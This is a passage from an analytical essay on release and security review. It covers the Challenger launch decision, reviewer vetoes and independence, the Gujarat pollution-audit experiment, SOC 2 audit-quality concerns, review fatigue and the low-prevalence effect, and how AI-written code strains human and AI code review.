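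Vaughan concluded that the disaster was "a mistake, not misconduct". She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules, and that the engineers who objected that night had repeatedly recommended flying with the same problem. The engineers' charts were also inconsistent with their request for a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, because they included data suggesting that the rings would seal at 30°F and had leaked at 75°F. In NASA's culture, every recommendation needed rigorous numbers, and managers applied that standard to a recommendation not to launch. Vaughan thinks, with hindsight, that the engineers' concern should have been enough to stop the launch.

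Allinson objects that this account leaves nobody responsible. If culture determined everyone's behaviour, nobody could have chosen differently. Yet NASA had already made choices, including picking the booster design that ranked lowest of four on engineering. Allinson also thinks following the rules is no excuse when the rules are leading to disaster.

Vaughan's own evidence partly supports this objection. During Thiokol's private discussion, the top decision maker at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was listing the people to call to cancel the launch. The outcome was still open, and a few managers settled it in half an hour. But Vaughan is persuasive about the years before, when no single decision looked reckless, so both accounts can be right about different periods.

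The lesson for reviewers is to compare each release with the original requirement, not the last release. Allinson quotes Feynman's bridge analogy. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

### Should security reviewers have a veto?

The case for a veto is that people who want to release a product have a release date, a budget and customers to point to, while reviewers often have only a concern. A veto forces the others to address that concern and gives teams a reason to bring problems to reviewers early. It also makes holding the release the default if the two sides still disagree on release day.

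But a formal right to refuse does little when the consequences of using it are too severe for the people who hold it. Thiokol had something close to a veto and gave it up within the hour, and the presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers did so to accommodate a major customer. FedRAMP used its veto and then reversed itself.

Vetoes also encourage teams to avoid the review. Microsoft's list of immediate failures includes falsely claiming that a product is exempt or that it has passed, which suggests that teams had tried both, or that Microsoft expected them to. Some resentment of vetoes would be justified. The careful reviewer in the earlier example stopped 30 defective launches and 19 sound ones, so about two in five refusals were mistakes. A team that has lost a month to a mistaken refusal will look for a way to avoid the next review.

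When people can't avoid a strict rule, they ask for exceptions. An organisation probably needs them, because some requirements won't fit some products, but it can stop exceptions from becoming permanent. Each exception should have an expiry date and an owner, and each renewal should need approval from one level higher than the last. Under that rule, the second waiver of the booster constraint would have gone above Mulloy, and the top of NASA would have heard about the seals well before the sixth waiver.

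Conditional approvals need similar treatment, because reviewers lose most of their leverage once they approve. It helps if the approval lapses automatically unless somebody verifies by a set date that the applicant has met the conditions. That checking takes people, and FedRAMP has lost many of its staff.

An alternative to the veto is to let a named executive accept the risk in writing, as in Microsoft's appeals. The executive can weigh the risk against the cost of delay, which a security reviewer may be badly placed to judge. The written record also makes it much harder to claim later that nobody knew. In Challenger's case, the launch director and the two most senior shuttle managers testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about them, which is plausible, though easy to say after a disaster.

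A signature alone is not enough, though. Before the Challenger launch, Hardy asked for Thiokol's final recommendation in writing, and Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed it. The next morning William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, heard that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch. He saw the signed page and did not pass the concern on. The page recorded the conclusion but not that Thiokol's engineers still objected. A written acceptance of risk should therefore include the reviewers' objection in their own words, and the executive should hear it from them directly.

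It should also record a plain yes or no. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. One of its executives testified to having told staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that witnesses disagreed about whether Rockwell had proposed a postponement or only raised "a concern".

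Vaughan doubts that personal accountability prevents this kind of disaster. In *Rational Choice Situated Action and the Social Control of Organizations*, she argues that once people regard a deviation as normal, the threat of punishment has no effect. This seems right about people who don't see the danger, but it may not be true of those who do. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued against launching that night and told NASA's managers that he wouldn't want to have to defend the decision to a board of inquiry. An executive who has to sign beneath a specific objection is at least more likely to notice the danger.

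For an official to accept a risk, somebody also has to be able to describe it. Otherwise, the official is only accepting that the risk is unknown. FedRAMP's warning left each agency to accept the risks of GCC High, but the reviewers hadn't been able to work out what those risks were, and many agencies have fewer experts than FedRAMP did.

For most products, it is probably best for a refusal to stand unless a named executive outside the product team overrules it in writing. The evidence comes from a handful of cases, not from comparisons between organisations with and without vetoes. An absolute veto makes more sense when releases are rare and the harm would be irreversible. A mistaken refusal then delays a release by weeks or months, which is minor compared with the possible harm, and attempts to skip the review are easier to notice when there are few releases.

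## What makes a reviewer independent

Thiokol's managers withdrew their objection to launching Challenger because they wanted to satisfy a major customer. Reviewers can refuse, and keep refusing, much more easily when they don't depend on the people under review. A reviewer is independent to the degree that their pay, selection, career and access don't depend on those people. Reviewers can be independent in some of these respects but not others, so calling a review "independent" isn't very informative unless you say in what respect.

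### Five parts of independence

Five questions cover most of it:

- Who selects the reviewer? If the team does, reviewers can win work by being lenient.
- Who pays, and how much? A fee too small to cover the work will buy a review that nobody really did.
- Who controls the reviewer's career, including promotions and the next contract?
- Who controls access to the evidence?
- Who may publish the findings?

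Pressure on a reviewer can come from a company that isn't under review. American accountants face this risk with SOC 2 reports, for which they examine how well a company protects its customers' data. Many companies prepare for the examination with a software vendor's tool, and the vendor often refers them to an accountant. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that can compromise the accountant. They might let the vendor set the fee or the deadline, sit in on the accountant's discussions with the client, or charge the accountant for access to evidence. A clause against "disparaging" the vendor might stop the accountant from telling the client about a problem. An accountant who gets most of their clients from one vendor also has a strong reason to keep that vendor happy.

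Four common kinds of reviewer differ on all five questions. Arrangements vary a lot, but these are typical:

| | Peer on another team | Internal safety group | Hired auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The team or a shared manager | Company leadership | The company under review | The government |
| Pay | The company | The company | The company under review | Taxpayers or industry fees |
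| Career | Managers the two teams share | Company leadership | A firm that wants to keep the client | The government, though some staff later want industry jobs |
| Access | Broad | Broad, if leadership supports it | Whatever the contract allows | Legal powers, but often only the documents the company supplies |
| Publication | The company decides | The company decides | The contract decides | The regulator decides, within secrecy laws |

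A regulator seems most independent in who pays it and what it can publish, while internal reviewers seem to have the best access. FedRAMP's staff worked for the government, but they spent years asking Microsoft for diagrams that an internal reviewer could probably have requested from a colleague. A hired auditor may actually be less independent than an internal group, because the company can replace the auditor next year, while an internal group can survive an unpopular finding if the chief executive protects it.

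### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants there to submit an annual audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

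Auditors need technical qualifications, must renew their certification every two years, and may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can strike off anyone who files an inaccurate report. Even with these safeguards, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. Plants that disclosed what they paid for an audit reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000.

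In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report what happened when they worked with the regulator to change the system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
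2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

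The colleges also rechecked some plants under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The rechecks found 59 percent over the limit and only 19 percent in that band. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants in the reform, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

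About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at the plants in the reform than at those in the ordinary system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, here among all the rechecked or surveyed samples of a pollutant.) Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

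The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened it with closure or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time for plants less than 50 percent over the limit.

A second report on the project, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a separate test in which government inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. The plants did not pay these inspectors, so a reviewer's financial independence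 may not be enough if the findings have too few consequences.

### Which part of the reform worked

Nobody can say how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reform got all four parts. Testing every combination would take 16 groups of only about 30 plants each.

The parts also depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee, or return some of it to the plant in exchange for being hired. Without random assignment, plants could keep choosing lenient auditors, so auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees might still be unable to afford the measurements. Because a part that does nothing alone could be essential in combination, it may not make sense to credit each part with a share of the improvement.

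Pollution readings reported from plants in the reform jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump at other plants. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus had its own effect. That seems likely, but the researchers had also just shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, and this feedback may have helped. There is also tentative evidence that rechecks improve accuracy. Auditors working under the ordinary system reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently been rechecked.

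The reform left two parts of independence mostly unchanged. Plants still knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, and auditors gained no new right to publish. The experiment can't show how much surprise visits or a new right to publish would have added. It ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors.

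Copying the rechecks is harder in other fields. A second person can measure pollution again a few days later, but two competent people can disagree about whether a product is safe to launch. Seeded defects can partly solve this problem, because whoever planted them knows the right answer. A low chance of a recheck also deters only people who do many reviews. If each review has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invents ten sets of readings has an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. A reviewer who approves one big release a year has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a recheck that year, so it would make more sense to recheck every review of a rare release.

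### When the buyer wants a certificate

The market for security audits is similar. A business customer may refuse to sign a contract until its supplier produces a SOC 2 report. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant who writes the report, and mostly wants to close the deal. The customer would benefit from learning about weaknesses, but may check only that the report exists.

Accountants warned about this in February 2026, in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. One of them, Terry O'Brien, said that any five reports from some high-volume providers would be identical except for the client's logo.

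The following month, an anonymous customer made much more serious allegations against Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for these audits. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, supplied fake evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never happened, and steered almost all its clients to audit firms that signed whatever they were given. According to a summary by the security advisory firm IANS, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis of leaked documents found nearly identical language, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports.

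Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not issue reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently and reach their own conclusions, and that customers can choose their auditor. It says the board minutes are templates for customers to edit, and that reports built on the same standards will naturally share language.

Shared templates could explain a lot of the repeated wording, including the errors, but not another allegation in IANS's summary, that some conclusions existed before the period under audit had ended. If that is true, the conclusions can't have depended on the evidence, and the reports were rubber stamps. Delve itself also says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors test anything. That could be harmless if the draft only describes the customer's systems, but it would be a serious problem if the draft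 already contained the results.

DeepDelver is also candid about the customer's side. Delve first asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $13,000 during the sales call. Once the customer made clear that it was considering a competitor, Delve dropped the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a security test. DeepDelver now sees plenty of warning signs, but the customer mainly wanted to finish quickly. The company adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. It also won business with the help of a Delve-hosted web page that listed protections it did not have. DeepDelver's anonymity and anger make the account less reliable, but these admissions are easier to believe because they reflect badly on the customer.

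The startup investor Y Combinator has since dropped Delve, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), and Inc. reports that several of Delve's clients announced they were moving to rivals. Delve later said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and offering customers free repeat audits. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Karun Kaushik, one of Delve's founders, apologised and wrote that the company "fell short of our own standard". His statement was not an admission of fraud, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegations.

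Accounting firms in the US undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. In May 2026 the profession's national body, the AICPA, warned these reviewers that inspecting one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may pull about five files from different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. This change is sensible because a copied report can look good by itself.

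But the company that wants the certificate still chooses and pays the accountant. Compared with the Gujarat reforms, the profession has improved rechecks but hasn't changed how accountants are selected and paid. Duflo and colleagues expect rechecks alone to be a weak incentive when leniency still wins business. Customers could do more, since a SOC 2 report is of little use to a supplier whose customers reject it. A large customer could also insist on choosing the accountant.

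### Freedom from pressure and distance from the work

The Gujarat results suggest that independent reviewers are valuable, which seems to conflict with DORA's finding that approval by people outside the team does not make software changes safer.

Reviewers can be free from pressure without being distant from the work, so the conflict mostly goes away. The Gujarat reform changed who chose and paid the auditors, but the auditors still went to the plant and took samples from the chimney. If anything, the reform brought them closer to the work, because the fee now covered the cost of doing it. An approval board is further from the work but isn't necessarily under less pressure, since its members may report to the same executives as the team and have bonuses that depend on the same launch.

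These qualities also prevent different failures. Reviewers under pressure may avoid looking for problems or keep quiet about what they find, while reviewers too far from the work are likely to look and miss the problems. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure smoke, so reducing the pressure on them helped a great deal. A board member who has read only a short summary of a code change won't find the bug in it, however secure their job is. The judges of the US surveillance court have very secure jobs, but they still missed hundreds of errors because they never saw the files.

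DORA's finding comes from a survey, whereas the Gujarat study was a randomised experiment, so the boards may work better than DORA's finding suggests. Even a perfect study showing that boards achieve nothing would be evidence against independence only if the board members were free from pressure and had examined the changes closely.

### Do independent reviewers know enough?

A stronger objection is that reviewers who are free from pressure usually know the product less well. The people who know a product best tend to be the ones who built it, and they want it to succeed. An outsider may miss a subtle flaw or waste everyone's time on a harmless one.

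Whether an outside reviewer's disadvantage can be fixed depends on what the reviewer lacks. General expertise is the easiest to supply. The colleges that did the rechecks in Gujarat had plenty of experience sampling pollution, because they were certified to audit the state's most polluting plants. They never audited the plants in the experiment, so they had no clients there to protect.

Outside reviewers often have the expertise but don't see the underlying evidence. This was true of FedRAMP's reviewers and of the companies that relied on the manufacturer's conclusions about the Boeing 787's battery. Reviewers can get the raw test results, and the right to run new tests, without becoming less independent. This access makes the review harder for the team, which may be one reason teams prefer to say that outsiders wouldn't understand.

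Reviewers need time to become familiar with a product, which creates a trade-off with independence. Google's launch reviewers needed about six months of training even though they already worked at the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it may be better to assign auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business.

Suppose a reviewer has 50 days a year for a product and needs 30 of them in the first year to learn how it works. If the organisation changes reviewers every year, each has 20 days left for the review. A three-year term raises the average to 40 days a year, and a six-year term raises it to 45. Most of the benefit comes from the first few years, so there is little reason to keep the same reviewer indefinitely. The product team should also have no power to end the term early or renew it, because a reviewer with a fixed three-year term has less reason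 to please the team than one who needs a new contract every year.

Reviewers who serve long terms, however, may come to see things the way the team does. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat experiment shows that better incentives can change what auditors report, but it doesn't settle whether incentives can overcome this attachment, because the researchers made new assignments each year and auditors had little time to grow attached to a plant. If Bazerman is right, even a well-paid reviewer with complete job security will need someone else to recheck their work.

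Some knowledge never gets written down, such as why the engineers rejected an earlier design. The team can supply it by naming an engineer who must answer the reviewer's questions but has no say in the decision. Fagan's inspections similarly paired an outside moderator with a team that knew the software.

So the objection is a good argument against handing an outsider a thick report two days before launch, but a much weaker one against giving them a month, access to the raw evidence and an engineer to question. The longer review is expensive, and the organisation has to start it well before the release date.

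In a small field, reviewers' careers are harder to separate from the companies they review. If only a few companies build a product, most people who understand it have worked for one of them or may want to. Reviewers of frontier AI models are often in this position. Banning reviewers from taking a job with a company for a year or two after reviewing it would help, but it would put off some of the best candidates unless someone paid them for the wait. That money should not come from the company they reviewed.

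## Review fatigue and habituation

A reviewer who is free from pressure and has all the evidence can still approve a defective product because they have stopped looking closely. People call this review fatigue, but the term lumps together four problems:

- Overload: reviewers have more to examine than they have time for, so they skim.
- Tiredness within a session: attention drops after a stretch of continuous work and recovers with rest.
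- Habituation: scrutiny falls over weeks or months of uneventful approvals, however well rested the reviewer is.
- Rarity: people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears.

Reviewers may miss defects because they are tired, overloaded or habituated, or because defects are rare, and a remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for the others. A day off helps a tired reviewer, but it doesn't shorten the queue or make defects more common. An organisation can look for the cause by planting defects and recording when reviewers miss them. Misses that rise with the length of the queue suggest overload, and misses that rise towards the end of a session suggest tiredness. If the most experienced reviewers miss more than newer ones, habituation is a likely cause.

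### More changes than anyone can read

Software developers increasingly use AI to write code, and people still have to review much of it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had very heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 others, sampled at random from people who had recently commented on code.

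The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. IBM's inspection teams in the 1970s covered about 150 lines an hour, and at that pace a reviewer would get through 900 to 1,500 lines a week. Modern tools may allow a faster pace, but developers with AI can write that much code far faster than anyone can inspect it.

Among respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 60 percent said they now saw oversized changes more often, and 13 percent less often. Similarly, 47 percent said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19 percent said they did so less often. More than half felt more mentally drained by reviewing. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

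These are people's impressions, only 9 percent of those invited gave usable answers, and nobody counted the defects that got through. Some other evidence also links load to quality. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which reviewers' workload, the complexity of a change and the amount of rewritten code all affected review quality.

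Using AI to review code has not obviously solved the problem. In the survey, 82 percent had used it for reviews, and most of those asked said it made their reviews better and faster. But people who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues turn to AI for help. If AI is also producing the code, the queue can grow even when every review is faster.

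### Does a long session make reviewers worse?

In the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Many later laboratory studies found similar declines. Some regulators now require frequent breaks, such as every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners.

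The largest study of people doing their real jobs found no clear decline in detection. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 experts. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change significantly as they examined up to 200 women without a break. Their time per woman fell from about 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7 percent to 3.2 percent. In part of the study, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women, so the order of the cases doesn't explain these changes.

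A modest decline is still possible. Assuming a steady effect, the confidence interval is consistent with a drop of up to about a fifth in the odds of finding a cancer between the first woman and the 200th. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a fall of about 5 percent over the first 100 cases, although the radiologists may have put off their harder cases.

The English experts also chose when to take breaks, so they could stop when they felt tired, unlike a reviewer who has to finish a long safety report before the next day's launch meeting. Reading a mammogram takes about a minute, while a code reviewer may need to keep a dozen files in mind. Fagan's two-hour limit for inspections came from experience with code, and these results are not a good reason to drop it.

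### Why people miss what is rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search pictures for a target that appeared in 50, 10 or 1 percent of them. As targets became rarer, the share people missed rose from 7 to 16 to 30 percent, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, which lists several replications of this result.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people saw the rare targets but pressed the "absent" key too quickly. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, fruit and clothing. Half of them missed 10, 19 and 31 percent of the tools as the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50 to 10 to 2 percent. The other half could press a key to correct their previous answer and missed only 4, 10 and 10 percent, a rise small enough to be chance.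 But each person was shown only 20 tools at the 2 percent rate, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

Fleck and Mitroff thought radiologists would probably avoid the problem because they spend much longer on each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

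Psychologists use two measures to describe what changes. Let H be the share of targets that a person reports and F the share of non-targets that they wrongly report, and let z convert a share into a position on the bell curve. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This threshold, called the criterion, shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, which is how well they could tell targets from everything else, did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger criterion shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the 1.8 figure.

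The radiologists don't fit this pattern perfectly. They wrongly flagged 27 percent of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic. With those figures, the formulas give a criterion of about −0.3 in the laboratory and +0.2 in the clinic, which is the expected shift. But sensitivity also falls, from about 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cancers, that drop could be chance, or something besides rarity may have made the clinic harder.

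Demanding more evidence for something rare is usually sensible, because most odd-looking things are harmless. It becomes a problem in a release review, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Training reviewers to see better may not help much, because they may already have noticed the problem and decided it was probably nothing. It seems more promising to make doubts easier to raise, for example by letting a reviewer ask for one more test without formally holding the release.

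Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right, because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers may likewise learn from uneventful launches to expect no problems.

Reviewers may also miss some types of defect because they are rare. Players of an airport-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A review team that finds minor bugs every week could therefore be bad at finding the kind of defect that turns up once in five years.

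All these people were searching images, so the percentages don't apply to documents or code. But reviewers of mature products also look for something rare and get used to answering "no problem".

### Do reviewers relax over the months?

The best data on habituation in software come from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which studied open-source projects between January and July 2025. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from AI coding agents, programs that write and submit code largely by themselves, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

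Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent. The share of reviews in which the reviewer asked for changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. In the rest, the reviewer commented without giving a verdict. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half of their reviews than in the first, 28 percent approved less often, and the rest did not change.

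Either habituation or better code could explain this result. Developers updated all four of the study's main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly.

They ruled out two other explanations. The changes did not get smaller. Reviewers also did not become more lenient in general, because approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 38 percent in January to 29 percent in June. Neither finding counts against the idea that the agents improved.

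Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because the reviewers whose rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same correlation, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. They also found that approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date. That seems harder to explain by improvements in the agents, since a software update reaches everybody at about the same time.

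The reviewers may have got better at using the agents, though. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in 40 percent of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. Such a developer learns which tasks the agent handles well and how to describe them. Their later changes would deserve more approvals, and the improvement would depend on how much they had used the agent, not on the date.

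Overload may be involved as well. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests longer queues.

Agarwal and colleagues also found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review, but by early 2026 this had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written changes. Both findings could be right, because more people may be reviewing changes while each reviews less closely. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their trends reverse depending on whether they count the developer who ran the agent as an independent reviewer.

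Habituation probably explains some of the rise in approvals, but nobody knows how much. A fairer test would give new and experienced reviewers the same changes, some with seeded defects. If the experienced reviewers found fewer defects despite knowing more, better code could not explain the difference.

### Polished work that its author can't explain

Reviewers have long used shortcuts to decide how closely to read. A clear description and a full set of tests used to suggest that the author had thought about the change, because producing them took effort. AI can now produce both for code that the author has barely read.

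In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47 percent of respondents said that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become less common, while 20 percent said they had become more common. But 49 percent said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26 percent said they met them less often. More respondents also reported an increase in subtly incorrect code than a decrease. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their email, which the team noticed only after accepting it.

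An author's reputation is also a less useful guide to how closely to read a change. One interviewee used to read changes less closely if they came from a colleague whose code usually worked, but now felt that every change needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. Few people can keep that up all day, so some polished changes will get less attention than they need.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they did not reject AI-written changes outright. They wanted a reason for the change that fitted the project, testing beyond routine automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Written explanations are weak evidence that these conditions are met, since AI can write those too. A reviewer can learn more by asking the author in conversation what would break if the change were wrong.

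Both surveys show what reviewers worry about. Neither measures how many more defects people miss when the work looks polished.

### When AI writes both the work and its review

Rahman and colleagues cite research finding that many AI-written changes get no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does happen. Some companies have gone further. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code.

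An AI reviewer doesn't get bored and can read every line of every change, but it can miss the same defects as the author. Suppose a model writes code with 100 defects and can recognise 70 of them when it rereads its work. Once it has fixed those, another pass by the same model will find few of the remaining 30, because they are the ones it can't recognise. Its second report will list almost no defects, which will reassure anyone who reads only the report. A different model helps only to the extent that it recognises defects the first one misses. Some of the interviewees who had several agents review one change said that the agents sometimes caught the same issues.

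AI reviewers also tend to find the easier problems. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which people with AI help reported more minor issues but no more serious ones. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54 percent said AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time. One interviewee had seen AI comments that sounded plausible but made no sense, and had seen authors introduce new problems by following them.

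People may also do less of the review themselves. Forty-six percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and this was the only major problem with AI review for which developers had no helpful strategy. Reviewers could write down their own findings before they open the AI's. That keeps the two sets independent, but it takes longer, and a reviewer with a long queue will be tempted to skip it.

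### Checks by the author first

Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies had helped most, apart from using AI to review. These came out on top:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
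| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Accept only finished changes for review | 41% | 15% |

The ranking favours common strategies, because people chose among those they had seen. Only 12 percent had seen training or dedicated sessions for sharing knowledge, but 10 percent put these in their top two, so most of those who had seen them seem to have valued them.

These are opinions, and the study did not test whether any of the strategies led reviewers to find more defects. Checks by the author should still reduce the number of defects that escape, even though they make defects rarer and so easier for the reviewer to miss. For example, with miss rates borrowed from the 2005 experiment, if 100 of 1,000 changes are defective and the reviewer misses 16 percent of them, 16 defects escape. If authors' checks cut the defective changes to 10 and the reviewer then misses 30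 percent, only three escape.

### Smaller submissions and load limits

Smaller submissions have the same side effect. If a 5,000-line change has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious defect and the author splits it into 20 equal parts, each part has only about a 1 percent chance, so the reviewer gets used to approving. The total reading time stays the same, but the reviewer can finish each part in one sitting. That probably makes splitting worthwhile, as long as somebody also checks how the parts work together. Eighteen percent of the surveyed developers had seen their organisation block oversized changes, and 11 percent put this in their top two. At financial firms, smaller releases went with fewer problems, but that too is only a correlation.

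Researchers have tested limits on session length, with discouraging results. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of baggage screeners in which one group worked for 20 minutes at a time and another worked for up to an hour, taking breaks when they chose. Both groups caught the same share of simulated threats. Neither that study nor the mammography study tested a limit on the total amount of work. The main argument for such a limit is that reviewers cannot examine what they have no time to read. It works only if releases wait once reviewers reach the limit. Otherwise reviewers will skim the rest, or the organisation will hand most decisions to software, as Meta did.

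### Rotation and audits of approval runs

Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too many of the agents' changes, but they did not test this. Rotation should help if habituation is the problem, but it should do little if reviewers miss defects because they are rare, since the next reviewer will see just as few. Rotation also replaces reviewers who have come to know the product.

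In the mammography study, experts called back about 5 percent of women at the start of the working day and 3.5 percent by the two hundredth case, with no clear difference in the cancers they found. Fresh reviewers may likewise raise more objections without finding more defects. Where two people review each product, replacing one at a time would keep some of their knowledge.

Their other proposal, also untested, is to have someone take a second look when a reviewer approves many changes in a row. Whether a run is suspicious depends on the usual approval rate. If that rate is 42 percent, any given ten reviews would all end in approval by chance only about once in 5,000 times, so a run of ten is worth investigating. If it is 95 percent, the same result would occur 60 percent of the time. Reviewers who know about the audit can also break a run with a token objection, which checking a random sample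 of approvals avoids.

### Planting more of what reviewers seldom see

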